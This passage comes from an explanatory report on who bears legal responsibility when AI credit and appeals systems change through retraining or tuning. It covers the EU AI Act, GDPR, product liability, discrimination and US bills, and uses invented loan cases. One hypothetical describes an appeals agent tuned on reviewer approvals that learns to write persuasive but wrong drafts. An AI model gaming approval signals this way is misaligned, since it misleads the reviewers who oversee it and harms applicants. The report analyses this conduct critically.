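| Case | Main duties under the AI Act | Who owes the applicant her GDPR rights |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining | Vendor | Bank for the refusal. Vendor for any training it does for its own purposes |
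| Threshold | Bank, as deployer or as the new provider | Bank, and possibly the vendor if it calculates the score |
| Tuning | Supplier for the design and the bank for oversight, if the agent is high-risk | Bank for the appeal. Supplier for any tuning it does for its own purposes |

In the retraining case, the applicant's clearest rights are against the bank, but the bank may not know why the new version treats older people differently. The vendor may know, but under the AI Act it must provide its technical documentation mainly to the authorities. The investigator can therefore help the applicant question the bank while an authority demands the vendor's test results.

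Under the SCHUFA ruling, calculating a score is itself an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. Suppose the applicant scored 610 in both March and June, and was refused in June only because the bank had raised its cut-off. The vendor that calculated her score may then have to explain the refusal. Even if the vendor explained the score completely and accurately, she would still need the bank to explain why 610 was no longer enough.

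In the tuning case, the supplier can fall largely outside both sets of duties. If the agent isn't high-risk and the supplier tunes it only for this bank, the AI Act's high-risk duties don't apply and the supplier is merely a processor. The bank must then explain to the applicant a change that perhaps only the supplier's engineers understand.

### What a supply contract can change

A contract can decide which company pays in the end. Suppose the retraining led the bank to wrongly refuse 500 older applicants, and putting this right costs €2,000 each, or €1 million in total. If the contract requires the vendor to reimburse the bank up to a cap of €300,000, the bank bears the remaining €700,000. The size of the cap does not affect the applicants' rights against the bank.

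But the cap affects who has a reason to prevent the harm. If testing each version for its effect on older applicants would cost the vendor €400,000, the vendor would spend more on the tests than it could lose to this bank. The bank would have saved money by paying for the tests itself. An investigator can use such a clause to explain why neither company did the tests, though it doesn't excuse either company.

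Contracts can sometimes move duties as well as costs. Normally, a bank that puts its own name on a high-risk system becomes its provider. According to the AI Act Service Desk, this rule is "without prejudice to contractual arrangements" that allocate the obligations otherwise, so the vendor could agree to keep the provider's duties, which are mostly to make the system compliant and deal with authorities. Such an agreement doesn't remove the deployer's duty to explain a decision under Article 86, or the controller's duties under the GDPR. Labelling the vendor a "processor" in the contract also has no effect on the applicant's rights if the vendor in fact decides how to use the data.

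Some contract clauses are meant to keep a system outside a law. The law firm Stephenson Harwood suggests that companies outside the EU consider a clause stating that they don't intend anyone to use their system's outputs in the EU. A vendor could cite such a clause against a bank that ignored it. But the bank still has to explain why it refused the applicant, who never signed the clause.

The written agreement that Article 25(4) requires between a high-risk system's provider and its suppliers is more useful to an investigator. *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (Schnurr, 2026), a companion to the CERRE paper on modifications, describes supply chains where this agreement may be missing. A company that accesses a model through a cloud service may have a contract with the cloud company but none with the model's developer.

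Agents make the problem harder, because they can use outside web services while they work. The operator of such a service may not know that a high-risk system uses it, and so can't easily sign an agreement. The Act exempts many free and open-source components, but Schnurr notes that free web services typically don't have an open-source licence. It is unclear whether the duty covers them. He also warns that suppliers may refuse to serve high-risk systems if the duty seems uncertain or excessive. The bank might then use an agent with fewer sources of information, which wouldn't necessarily serve applicants better.

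The investigator should ask for the bank's contracts early and check whether they include notice of changes, the right to keep an old version, access for testing, and permission to use the bank's data for training. A bank that accepted automatic updates without a right to refuse them can't rely much on the argument that it couldn't stop version 10, because it agreed to those terms.

### Whether learning systems leave a responsibility gap

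In 2004, the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that learning machines break the usual link between control and responsibility. People hold a machine's manufacturer or operator responsible because that person can predict and control how it behaves. When a machine changes its own rules while in use, there may be nobody who can do this. He concluded that society must then either give up such machines or accept a responsibility gap that its traditional concepts can't close.

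The tuning case looks like an example, because no engineer told the agent to write persuasive but wrong drafts, and no reviewer approved a draft to teach it to do so. Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) notes that people generally can't trace a learned behaviour to a designer's specific choice, and expects that the origins of some behaviours will always be unknowable.

Critics reply that people still choose to deploy a system they can't predict, and that this choice can be blameworthy. Deborah Johnson, a philosopher of technology, argued in 2015 that a gap isn't inevitable, because people decide how to develop these systems and what responsibilities come with them. In the tuning case, the supplier could have prevented the agent from learning from approvals, even though it couldn't control what the agent learned, and the bank could have switched the tuning off.

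That reply works well here because the risk was already known. It would be weaker if the failure had been new and the supplier had tested for every danger researchers had described. Deploying a useful system under some uncertainty isn't automatically wrong, so the critics also need to show that the risk was unreasonable. Matthias may therefore be right that sometimes no one is to blame for a harm. But the bank's duty to explain its decisions doesn't depend on whether it could have predicted them.

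In 2021, Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci distinguished four responsibility gaps. In a culpability gap, nobody deserves blame. In a moral accountability gap, people can't understand or explain their own part in what happened. In a public accountability gap, citizens can't get an explanation from public institutions. In an active responsibility gap, the people who should prevent harm don't know that it's their task or can't carry it out.

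In the tuning case, active responsibility failed first. The supplier's engineers tracked acceptance, the bank's managers tracked speed, and nobody had the task of checking accuracy. This also led to a gap in moral accountability, because managers who never examined the drafts couldn't explain why they had relied on them. The supplier and the bank can still be to blame. A public accountability gap would arise if a public agency used the agent. The closest equivalent for a private bank is being unable to answer a regulator.

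Santoni de Sio and Mecacci propose designing the technology and the organisation around it so that the system responds to people's relevant reasons and somebody understands both the system and their own responsibility for it. The appeals agent responded to whether reviewers clicked "accept", regardless of why they did. The bank could have partly fixed this by naming a manager who had to approve the tuning and test its effects every month.

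### When the nearest person gets the blame

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a human operator who takes the blame for a failure they had little control over. Unlike a car's crumple zone, which protects the driver, a moral crumple zone protects the technological system at the operator's expense. In the tuning case, the operator is the reviewer who approved the wrong draft.

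Psychological research helps to explain why. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) cites studies in which people generally judged events close to an outcome to be more responsible for it than earlier ones. People also tend to favour free and deliberate human actions over natural events as causes. Both tendencies apply to the reviewer, who acted deliberately and at the last step.

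However, the same article cites an experiment in which closeness hardly mattered when the earlier person had broken a norm and the later one hadn't. This is another reason for the investigator's report to put the bank's failure to test the agent before the reviewer's mistake.

Oversight rules can add to the problem. JOLT Digest, a Harvard law and technology publication, warns that a duty to oversee AI might turn people's ordinary mental limits into legal violations.

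A company can also cite its human reviewers as a defence. *Learn from the blame game when AI causes harm* (Killoran and Park, 2026) describes a lawsuit against the US insurer UnitedHealth over nH Predict, an algorithm used in decisions about care after a hospital stay. Families of patients who have died allege that the company knew the tool had a 90% error rate and counted on fewer than 1% of patients appealing. UnitedHealth denies wrongdoing and says the tool only guided human reviewers, who made every decision. The case was still open in April 2026. If the allegations are true, UnitedHealth would have gained from leaving the tool unchanged because so few patients appealed.

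Killoran and Park think that even misplaced blame can help an investigator. They agree that an AI system can't be responsible, but they treat complaints about "the algorithm" as clues. Complaints about not knowing how a system works suggest that it was poorly explained, and complaints about being unable to change its decision suggest a loss of human control. Moral outrage suggests that the system crossed a line that most people consider important. Their opinion article doesn't test whether these clues lead to the right organisation. It would still be worth asking the bank's reviewers whether they felt able to reject drafts, since a complaint from them could reveal the problem before an applicant's appeal does.

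### Five layers of human choice

Hilbert (2026), in *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows*, published in the journal PNAS, denies that learning breaks the chain of responsibility. He argues that people make deliberate choices at every stage of a machine learning system, and sorts these choices into five layers:

- Layer 0 is the objective. An investor or developer decides what the system will optimise.
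- Layer 1 is training. The developer chooses the data, the design and the feedback that shape the system.
- Layer 2 is deployment. A company chooses the users, instructions, safeguards and warnings.
- Layer 3 is use. Somebody gives the system a particular task.
- Layer 4 is the duty of care afterwards. Operators and users watch for harm and correct it.

At each layer, Hilbert asks whether the choice was attributable to a given party, whether it caused foreseeable harm, and what share of responsibility that party should bear. A party bears more responsibility the more specifically it intended the output. He compares a language model to a die with an enormous number of sides. The manufacturer chooses the shape of the die and whether to warn people about rare results, but not how a roll lands.

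In his view, the chain would break only if a system could replace its own objective with one that nobody could trace to a human choice, and no existing system can do that. Using another model to generate the reward only lengthens the chain.

The tuning case fits most of the layers. The supplier chose acceptance as the objective and built the training around it. The bank deployed the agent with too little review time and neglected its duty of care. But a reviewer's click belongs to two layers, because it completes one appeal (layer 3) and trains the agent for later appeals (layer 1). Reviewers intended only to complete the appeal. An investigator who applied the layers mechanically could assign reviewers a share of the responsibility for the training, which would repeat Elish's problem. That responsibility should instead belong to whoever decided to turn clicks into training data.

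*How to Count AIs* (2026) is less optimistic about human control. It describes an AI system's goals as a complex set of generalisations from its training data, training rewards, instructions, the user's request and its surroundings. It argues that no human will know or share the system's precise goals, and that human control is nominal. The two accounts disagree less than they seem to, because Hilbert accepts that nobody can predict the outputs and claims that somebody chose the process that produces them. That choice is enough to identify who must give an explanation. Blame also depends on what those people could have known, so the warning about unknown goals matters more when assigning blame.

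Tracing choices can also be easier than proving their effects. Hilbert, writing mainly about US courts, concedes that an outsider may be unable to show which design choice caused a harmful output, and that the law has trouble with behaviour that appears only after deployment. Tschider, in *Humans Outside the Loop*, also finds human choices behind every step of an AI product but concludes that there are very few legal options for remedying the harm. In the tuning case, the investigator can partly avoid the difficulty of proving cause by comparing the agent with an otherwise identical copy that never learned from approvals.

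### When unaccountability is built in

Nguyen and colleagues hold almost the opposite view, at least for some arrangements. They interviewed 13 technical, 7 legal and 7 sociotechnical AI professionals, with six years of experience on average, and used the interviews and the literature to derive nine categories of conditions under which nobody can be held accountable. Two of these conditions closely match the tuning case. User feedback, like models that train other models, can create chains of responsibility that are never resolved. Accountability can also erode over time as developers leave and systems change.

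One interviewee asked whether a developer who had set only the initial parameters was still accountable after the model had learned from new data for six months. Another said that AI developers might blame a component supplier, as an aircraft maker might. People who build or run AI systems may also not know that accountability standards exist, a problem that came up in the interviews but not in the academic papers.

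The interviews are useful evidence of how practitioners see the problem, but weaker evidence of how often accountability is impossible. The researchers recruited participants through LinkedIn and personal contacts, and conducted the interviews for a different project. One researcher coded all the transcripts, though the team discussed the results. They say the framework still needs testing in fields including credit scoring.

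*No One to Blame* reaches a more moderate conclusion than its title suggests. Nguyen and colleagues place the conditions on a scale by how hard they are to remedy. Some have known remedies, such as clearly assigning responsibility within a company. Most would require new rules or incentives, which companies that benefit from the present arrangement may resist. Only the conditions that depend on the AI system itself having human capacities, such as remorse, cannot be remedied. For those, Nguyen and colleagues suggest making people liable regardless of fault or restricting use of the system.

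On that scale, the tuning case is mostly fixable. The bank and the supplier both exist, and a regulator can question them. No manager was in charge of the tuning, which is an organisational failure the bank can correct. The case would be closer to the impossible end if the supplier had dissolved, the bank had kept no records, and the agent had learned from the approvals of many unidentified users.

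### Making the AI system legally responsible

Some writers would close the gap by giving AI systems legal personality, as the law does for companies. In 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider this for the most sophisticated autonomous robots, but in 2020 it opposed legal personality for AI systems. The main objection is that companies could avoid responsibility by assigning it to the system. The invented bank, for example, could name the appeals agent as the responsible party, although the agent has no money to pay the applicant and cannot change its own tuning.

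An AI agent's conduct can have legal consequences even if the agent isn't a legal person. Gervais and Nay (2026), in *The Phantom Agent*, argue that courts have long inferred intent from conduct or attributed it to organisations, which have no minds. According to Mondaq's *When Your AI Agent Acts On Its Own*, a law-firm commentary, the relevant factors would be the agent's autonomy, its persistence in pursuing a goal, whether its design encourages reliance, its opacity and where the company uses it. A court could then attribute the conduct to a developer, deployer or user, though these factors aren't yet a recognised legal test.

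A group at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center reaches a similar result using medieval English animal law. Harvard Magazine's *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?* explains that the group classifies AI systems by how dangerous they are and whether a person or organisation can answer for them, as the law once distinguished owned dogs from wolves. The appeals agent affects people's access to credit, and two identifiable companies could answer for it, so the group would probably compare it to a dangerous dog with an owner. The comparison leaves open which company is the owner, so the investigator would have to return to who chose the reward and who could check the drafts.

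## Obtaining compensation or sanctions

Suppose the applicant in the invented loan case borrows €10,000 from another lender instead. She repays it monthly over five years at 9% interest, while the bank would have charged 6%. She pays €207.58 a month instead of €193.33, so the refusal costs her about €855 in total. If the bank admits a mistake after a year and she moves the remaining debt there, her loss falls to about €295, plus any fee for early repayment.

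The refusal didn't injure her or damage her property. Lawyers call a loss like hers pure economic loss, and many liability rules exclude it. The table shows her main options in the EU.

| Route | Who would pay | What she must prove | Does it cover the €855? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product liability | Vendor, or a bank that substantially modified the model | A defect, a listed kind of damage and a causal link | No |
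| GDPR, Article 82 | Bank, and the vendor if it also broke the GDPR | A breach, damage and a causal link | Yes |
| Discrimination law | Usually the bank | Facts that suggest discrimination, which the bank must then disprove | Yes, if the law covers the characteristic and lending |
| Contract or misinformation | Bank | A promise, or a careless statement that she relied on | Often |
| National fault-based liability | Bank or vendor | Fault, damage and a causal link | Depends on the country |

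The AI Act isn't in the table because it lets an affected person complain to an authority but gives her no right to compensation.

### Product liability for software that learns

The EU's product liability rules date from 1985 (European Commission, *Liability for defective products*). They impose strict liability, which means the injured person doesn't have to prove that anyone was careless. Directive 2024/2853 replaces them for products supplied after 9 December 2026. Under the new directive, software counts as a product however the maker supplies it, including as a cloud service, and the provider of an AI system counts as its manufacturer (Legal 500, *Your Software Is About To Become A "Product"*, 2026).

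Under the Directive, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. According to Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026), courts must now also consider a product's ability to keep learning after deployment. The Directive's preamble adds that a manufacturer who designs a product that can develop unexpected behaviour remains liable if that behaviour causes harm.

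The new rules also restrict the old defence that a defect probably arose after the manufacturer supplied the product. Legal 500 notes that this defence no longer works if the defect comes from software or an update within the manufacturer's control, or from the lack of a necessary safety update. Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a law firm's guide for life science companies, says that a manufacturer keeps control for as long as it can supply updates, itself or through someone else. A vendor that retrains its model every month therefore can't escape liability for a defect in a later version by showing that the original was sound.

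These rules suit the hospital example from Ferrario and Hatherley, in which a retrained system recommends different care for some stroke patients and one of them deteriorates. The patient could claim for the injury without proving that the provider was careless. Staying within the limits of the conformity assessment wouldn't automatically protect the provider, because a system can meet its technical requirements and still be less safe than patients may expect. The patient would still have to link the injury to the update, which is difficult when a doctor made the final decision.

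A manufacturer can still escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. This is probably the most important remaining defence for a system that learns. Showing that the manufacturer's own engineers were surprised is not enough. A company that tunes a medical assistant on users' approval would struggle to use this defence, because the risk of such tuning has been public since OpenAI withdrew its GPT-4o update.

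Older products stay under the 1985 rules, and Legal 500's *Cross-border Class Actions, Collective Redress, And The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) predicts that the two regimes will overlap for about ten years. Retraining can move a product from the old rules to the new ones, because under the Directive's preamble a system that changes substantially through an update or continuous learning counts as newly supplied on the date of the change. A vendor that wants to stay under the old rules therefore has another reason to describe each retraining as minor.

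### Disclosure and presumptions

An injured person rarely has the test results or earlier versions of the system needed to prove a defect. Under the new Directive, a court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence once the claimant has presented enough facts to make the claim plausible. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court must protect trade secrets.

Germany's own law goes further. A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026) reports that German courts can also order disclosure from third parties, including suppliers and market surveillance authorities. The defendant may even have to compile information it already holds into a new document. If the defendant disobeys the order, the court presumes that the product is defective. This presumption does not apply when a third party refuses, which it can do to protect its trade secrets.

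That could help a patient obtain update records from a company that retrains a hospital's system on the provider's behalf. It doesn't help if the company has already deleted its logs. The AI Act may allow this after six months, although the patient normally has three years to sue. A court would then have to decide whether deleting the records counts as failing to disclose them.

The court must also presume a defect if the product breached a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of harm the claimant suffered. For a retrained system, a breach of the AI Act's accuracy requirement might qualify. A missing conformity assessment is less certain to qualify because it is a procedural failure. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant may only need to show that a defect or a causal link is likely. The defendant can rebut each of these presumptions.

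### Which countries have passed the new rules

A directive takes effect between private parties only through national legislation, which EU countries had until 9 December 2026 to pass. Germany published its act on 27 October. In late October, Legal 500 described Spain as still at an early stage. On 4 December, Matheson wrote that the Irish government expected to meet the deadline but had not yet published a draft law.

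In a country that misses the deadline, an injured person generally can't enforce the Directive against a private company. Courts there must still interpret existing national law in line with the Directive as far as they can, and the person may be able to claim compensation from the state.

The United Kingdom has so far only consulted on reform. The Law Commission, an independent body that recommends legal reforms, proposed in October 2026 that UK product liability should cover software and AI. Its final report is due in late 2027, after which the government will decide whether to legislate.

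### Why product liability doesn't cover the loan

The Directive covers death and personal injury, damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data that isn't used professionally. Personal injury now expressly includes medically recognised psychological harm. The preamble states that pure economic loss, invasion of privacy and discrimination don't create liability under the Directive by themselves.

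The Directive therefore does not cover the applicant's €855. It does cover financial losses that follow from a listed harm, such as lost wages during an illness. If the refusal had caused diagnosed depression, she could try to claim for that, but such claims are likely to be rare because she would have to persuade a court that a credit model was unsafe and not merely inaccurate.

### Compensation under the GDPR

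Article 82 of the GDPR entitles people to compensation for financial loss or distress caused by a breach of that law. In *Österreichische Post* (2023), the Court of Justice held that claimants must prove damage as well as a breach, but that the damage doesn't have to reach any minimum level of seriousness. Claimants don't have to prove fault. An organisation that broke the rules avoids liability only if it proves that it wasn't in any way responsible for the event that caused the damage.

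In the loan case, this works best if the bank misread her payslip. The bank would then have based its decision on inaccurate data, and a rerun of version 7 with the correct income shows that it would have approved her. That is strong evidence that the breach caused the €855 loss. If the vendor has deleted version 7, she may be able to prove the mistake but not what it cost her.

Other breaches are harder to connect to a loss. If the bank denied her human intervention, she has to show that a reviewer would probably have approved the loan. Suppose a court puts the chance of approval at 40%. In some countries she could recover 40% of her loss, or €342. In others she would recover nothing, because approval was less likely than not.

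She may have no claim under Article 82 of the GDPR if her data were correct, the bank followed the rules and version 10 simply refused more people. Article 82 compensates people for unlawful use of their data, and a model can become stricter without anyone breaking the GDPR.

She can also claim from the vendor if the vendor broke its own duties and contributed to the damage. If both companies are responsible, each owes her the full amount, and they can divide the cost between themselves afterwards. She can therefore be paid without working out which company controlled the change.

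### Discrimination claims

Suppose the applicant is over 65 and that version 10, which refused her in June, refuses 40% of applicants over 65 but only 28% of younger applicants with similar finances. That could be indirect discrimination, where an apparently neutral rule puts one group at a particular disadvantage without adequate justification. She wouldn't have to prove that anyone intended it.

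EU law bans discrimination in services on grounds of sex and ethnic origin, but leaves age discrimination in lending to national law. Where the ban applies, the claimant has to present facts that suggest discrimination, and the bank must then prove there was none. The claimant has no automatic right to the bank's figures, but in *Meister* (2012), a case about a rejected job applicant, the Court of Justice held that a complete refusal to provide information can count among the facts that suggest discrimination.

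Such a claim depends on a comparison between groups, so it isn't enough to show that refusals of older people rose between two versions. But the change affects the bank's defence. Good evidence about repayment that justified a small gap under version 1 can't justify a larger gap under version 10, so the bank needs evidence about the version that refused the claimant.

In the United States, *Mobley v. Workday* tests whether a software vendor can be liable as well as the organisation that uses its software. Derek Mobley, who is over 40, applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's hiring platform and received only rejections. He claims that its screening tools discriminated by age, race and disability. Workday argued that the employers made the hiring decisions. *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (Dickinson Wright, 2026) explains that in July 2024 a federal court in California let him proceed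 on the theory that the vendor itself, rather than its software, can be liable as the employer's "agent".

In May 2025 the court also allowed other people aged 40 or over who had applied since September 2020 to join the age claim. Both rulings were preliminary, and neither decided whether the tools discriminated. The software probably changed over those years, so the court may still have to decide whether results from different versions can support one claim.

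The ruling doesn't automatically extend to lending. The US Equal Credit Opportunity Act also bans age discrimination, with exceptions for some uses of age in statistically sound scoring, but it defines the responsible parties in different words. A borrower who was refused credit would need a separate court ruling on whether the credit model's vendor took part in the decision.

### Promises and wrong information

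In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a customer recovered a purely financial loss caused by a company's automated system. IBTimes Australia's *AI Safety for Business* recounts that the airline's chatbot wrongly told Jake Moffatt he could claim a bereavement discount after booking his flight. The airline refused the refund and argued that it wasn't liable for what its chatbot said. A tribunal in British Columbia rejected this argument because the chatbot was part of the airline's website. It found the airline liable for careless misinformation and awarded Moffatt about C$812, including interest and fees.

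This decision came from a small-claims tribunal and binds only the two parties. The tribunal didn't have to consider whether the chatbot's developer could be liable or how to treat a statement that was correct at first.

The invented bank's March letter raises that second problem. In it, the bank told the applicant that an income of €2,600 would have been enough, which was true of version 7. She could argue that the bank was careless not to mention that the requirement might change within weeks, especially if it knew that this often happened. But she would then recover only what she lost by relying on the letter, and she was presumably paid for the extra hours she worked. To recover the €855, she would probably have to persuade a court that the letter was a promise to lend.

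A bank that has to compensate applicants may try to recover the money from the vendor. In *The Risks And Disputes That May Arise In Agentic AI* (2026), the law firm Mayer Brown suggests that a customer could claim breach of good faith if a supplier's update makes an agent less accurate, even if the contract doesn't address this. But vendors' terms may hold the customer responsible. Dickinson Wright describes one large AI developer whose terms make the business customer "solely responsible" for the AI's mistakes. PYMNTS's *Who Is Legally Responsible When an AI Agent Causes Harm?* (2026) points out that such clauses don't bind consumers or regulators.

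### What the withdrawn AI Liability Directive would have added

In September 2022, the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive for fault-based claims under national law. In February 2025, it announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement.

To help claimants, the proposal would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about a high-risk system suspected of causing damage, and presume a breach of duty if a company refused. Under certain conditions, courts would also have presumed that a company's fault caused the AI system's output.

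The second change would have mattered most for a system that learns. Suppose the vendor breached the AI Act's data requirements when it trained version 10, and version 10 then refused the applicant. Without the presumption, she has to prove that better data would have led the model to approve her, which nobody can test without training another version. With the presumption, she would have had to show that the breach was reasonably likely to have influenced the output, and that the refusal caused her loss. The vendor would then have had to prove that the breach made no difference.

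The proposal wouldn't have guaranteed her the €855. It let each country decide which kinds of loss to compensate, and German law, for example, generally doesn't compensate pure economic loss caused by carelessness unless the defendant broke a rule meant to protect people from such loss. She also could have recovered the money only if the duty the vendor broke was meant to prevent her kind of damage. Still, the proposal could have covered financial loss and discrimination, which the new product liability rules leave out.

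### "The AI did it" as a defence in the United States

California's AB 316, in effect since 1 January 2026, bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the system autonomously caused the alleged harm. The supplier of the hypothetical appeals agent therefore couldn't defend against a Californian lawsuit by arguing that the agent had learned on its own to write persuasive but wrong drafts.

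AB 316 doesn't create a new right to compensation, so a claimant still needs another law to sue under. Defendants can still present evidence on causation, what they could have foreseen and the fault of others. The supplier could therefore argue that nobody could have foreseen what the agent would learn. That argument is close to the one the law bars, and courts will have to decide how much the two differ.

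The AI Agent Accountability Act, a federal bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy announced on 1 October 2026, covers only hacking. According to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*, an organisation that knowingly runs an AI agent would be liable if the agent recklessly causes hacking damage. A developer would be civilly and criminally liable if it had reason to know that its agent could hack and failed to take reasonable precautions. Federal and state attorneys general could sue to stop offences.

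US computer crime laws generally require intentional or knowing conduct, as Dickinson Wright notes. This is hard to prove against a company that didn't know what its agent was doing. The bill would ease this problem with the phrase "reason to know", but courts would have to work out how the phrase applies to an ability that an agent acquires only after release.

Graham (2026) reported in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* that the senators had introduced the bill. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, Congress had not passed any federal AI law by mid-October and was out of session until after the November elections. Dickinson Wright still described the bill as a proposal on 9 November. Even if Congress passes it, it won't help someone whose loan application a bank has rejected.

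The AI LEAD Act, a separate and broader proposal, would classify AI systems as products so that people could bring product liability claims, according to the Office of Senator Josh Hawley's *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*.

### Whether €855 is worth a lawsuit

Suppose the applicant needs a €2,000 expert report to prove her case, and the loser pays both sides' costs. If she wins, she gains €855. If she loses, she pays for her expert and, say, €1,500 of the bank's costs. She would need about an 80% chance of winning to break even on average. Few claims about a changed model have that good a chance before the bank has disclosed its evidence.

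An ombudsman is a better first step, because consumers can usually use the service for free and don't normally pay the bank's costs. In Germany, the private banks' ombudsman can bind a member bank in disputes worth up to €10,000. An ombudsman can readily correct a misread payslip, but may be less willing to judge whether an entire model version was faulty.

If the fault affected many people, they can share the cost of proving it. On the earlier figures, version 10 refuses about 45 more applicants over 65 each month than version 7 would, or 540 over a year. If each of them borrowed elsewhere on the same terms as the applicant, together they lost €461,700. The €60,000 audit from the earlier example would cost them about €111 each.

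The EU's Representative Actions Directive allows approved organisations, such as consumer associations, to seek compensation for a group when a company breaks certain EU laws, including the GDPR, the product liability rules and the AI Act. According to Legal 500, all member states now have such procedures. Whether a group can bring a claim based only on age discrimination would depend on national law.

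The organisation would still have to run both versions on each file to find the people whom only version 10 refused. Some of them may not have borrowed elsewhere, which makes their loss harder to value. Countries can also require people to opt in to a claim. If only 5% of the 540 people do, the claim covers 27 people, and the audit costs more than they can recover.

### How liability and fines affect monitoring

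Compensation and fines also influence what companies do before anyone is harmed. Suppose the vendor could prevent all 540 refusals by spending €60,000 a year on testing how each version affects older applicants.

If the vendor were strictly liable for the harm but only 5% of those affected claimed, it would expect to pay about €23,000 a year, which is less than the tests cost. A group claim covering 60% of them would raise this to about €277,000 and give the vendor good reason to test. A possible €1 million fine would also give it good reason to test, but only if it thought its chance of being fined was more than 6% a year.

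The maximum fines are much higher than that. Authorities can fine a company up to 4% of its worldwide annual turnover or €20 million, whichever is higher, for the most serious GDPR breaches. For breaches of the AI Act's duties on high-risk systems, the maximum is generally 3% or €15 million. But the likelihood of a fine matters as much as its size, and the Dutch benefits case shows that an investigation can take years. Fines also go to the state, so the applicant would still be €855 worse off. An order to stop using version 10 may help later applicants more than a fine would.

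Under fault-based liability, a vendor that took reasonable care owes nothing, even if its model harmed someone. This rewards testing, but only the kind that courts expect. It can also discourage a vendor from looking for harm, because a test that reveals a problem proves that the vendor knew about it. Requiring companies to disclose evidence, and presuming against those that have none, reduces this problem because ignorance no longer protects the vendor. Under strict liability, the vendor pays whether it knew or not, so it gains less by not looking, although its test results could still help a claimant prove a defect.

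### How they affect useful updates

Liability rules can also discourage updates that would help people. Suppose an update would reduce the number of people wrongly refused each year from 150 to 100, sparing 80 people and wrongly refusing 30 others. But if the vendor had to pay €855 for every wrongful refusal, the update would reduce the vendor's annual bill from €128,250 to €85,500, giving the vendor a reason to release it.

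But the 30 people could compare the two versions to show exactly what changed their result, while the 150 would have to show that a long-standing model was wrong. If only the 30 could win in practice, the update would cost the vendor €25,650, while keeping the old model would cost it nothing. A rule that allowed claims only over changes would therefore give vendors a reason to keep outdated models. The product liability rules partly avoid this problem for physical harm, because a manufacturer can also be liable for failing to supply a necessary safety update.

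Strict liability for every wrongful refusal would give lenders a reason to approve risky loans, which can harm borrowers more than a refusal would. No model predicts repayment perfectly, and a lender would owe compensation for refusing someone who would have repaid but not for lending to someone who couldn't.

For lending, fault-based liability with disclosure and presumptions is therefore the better basis for compensation. Regulators should add fines for failing to monitor, since these don't depend on refused applicants discovering they have a claim. Strict liability is more suitable for systems that can injure people, because injuries are easier to identify and a manufacturer has less reason to accept more of one kind of mistake to reduce another.

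### The case for and against new liability rules

Supporters of new rules argue that existing law may not cover some harms. Rossini (2026), in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*, sees essential gaps in liability for AI agents, especially in the liability of the underlying models' developers. At a Senate hearing on 30 September 2026, where the July break-in at Hugging Face was a main subject, Hawley argued that AI developers should pay for faulty products as other manufacturers do (Krishnan, 2026, *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident*).

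The European debate has also revived. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute names several members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei and Axel Voss, who see gaps in the law. Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's vice-president for technology, has said that the AI Act is enough to address the risks of autonomous agents.

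Her view is stronger on prevention than on compensation, because the AI Office's enforcement powers do not compensate people who have lost money. According to Uuk, the Office has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026, by demanding information and potentially by imposing fines.

Opponents of new rules can also argue that courts already have enough law to apply. Dickinson Wright lists contract, negligence, consumer protection and discrimination law among the laws that cover AI agents in the United States, and cites two lawsuits against OpenAI over its agents and products. New rules could duplicate these laws and make small suppliers leave the market. President Trump has repeatedly rejected further regulation because he thinks it could slow American technology.

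Relying on lawsuits to keep AI safe works only if people can win them. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*, reports that the White House prefers lawsuits to new rules, but that experts doubt US law covers agents that go out of control. A government that prefers lawsuits therefore has its own reason to make liability clearer.

The loan case supports a narrow reform better than a general one. The applicant already has a workable claim if the bank used a wrong income figure. Her claim is much weaker if the vendor carelessly trained version 10, because she can't see the evidence, may not be able to prove what better training would have changed, and may live in a country that doesn't compensate pure economic loss. The EU could address this by reviving the withdrawn proposal's rules on disclosure and causation for high-risk systems that make decisions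 about people, and by stating that financial loss qualifies for compensation. Vendors would face more claims, but a vendor that had tested each version and kept the results would have the evidence to rebut the presumption.
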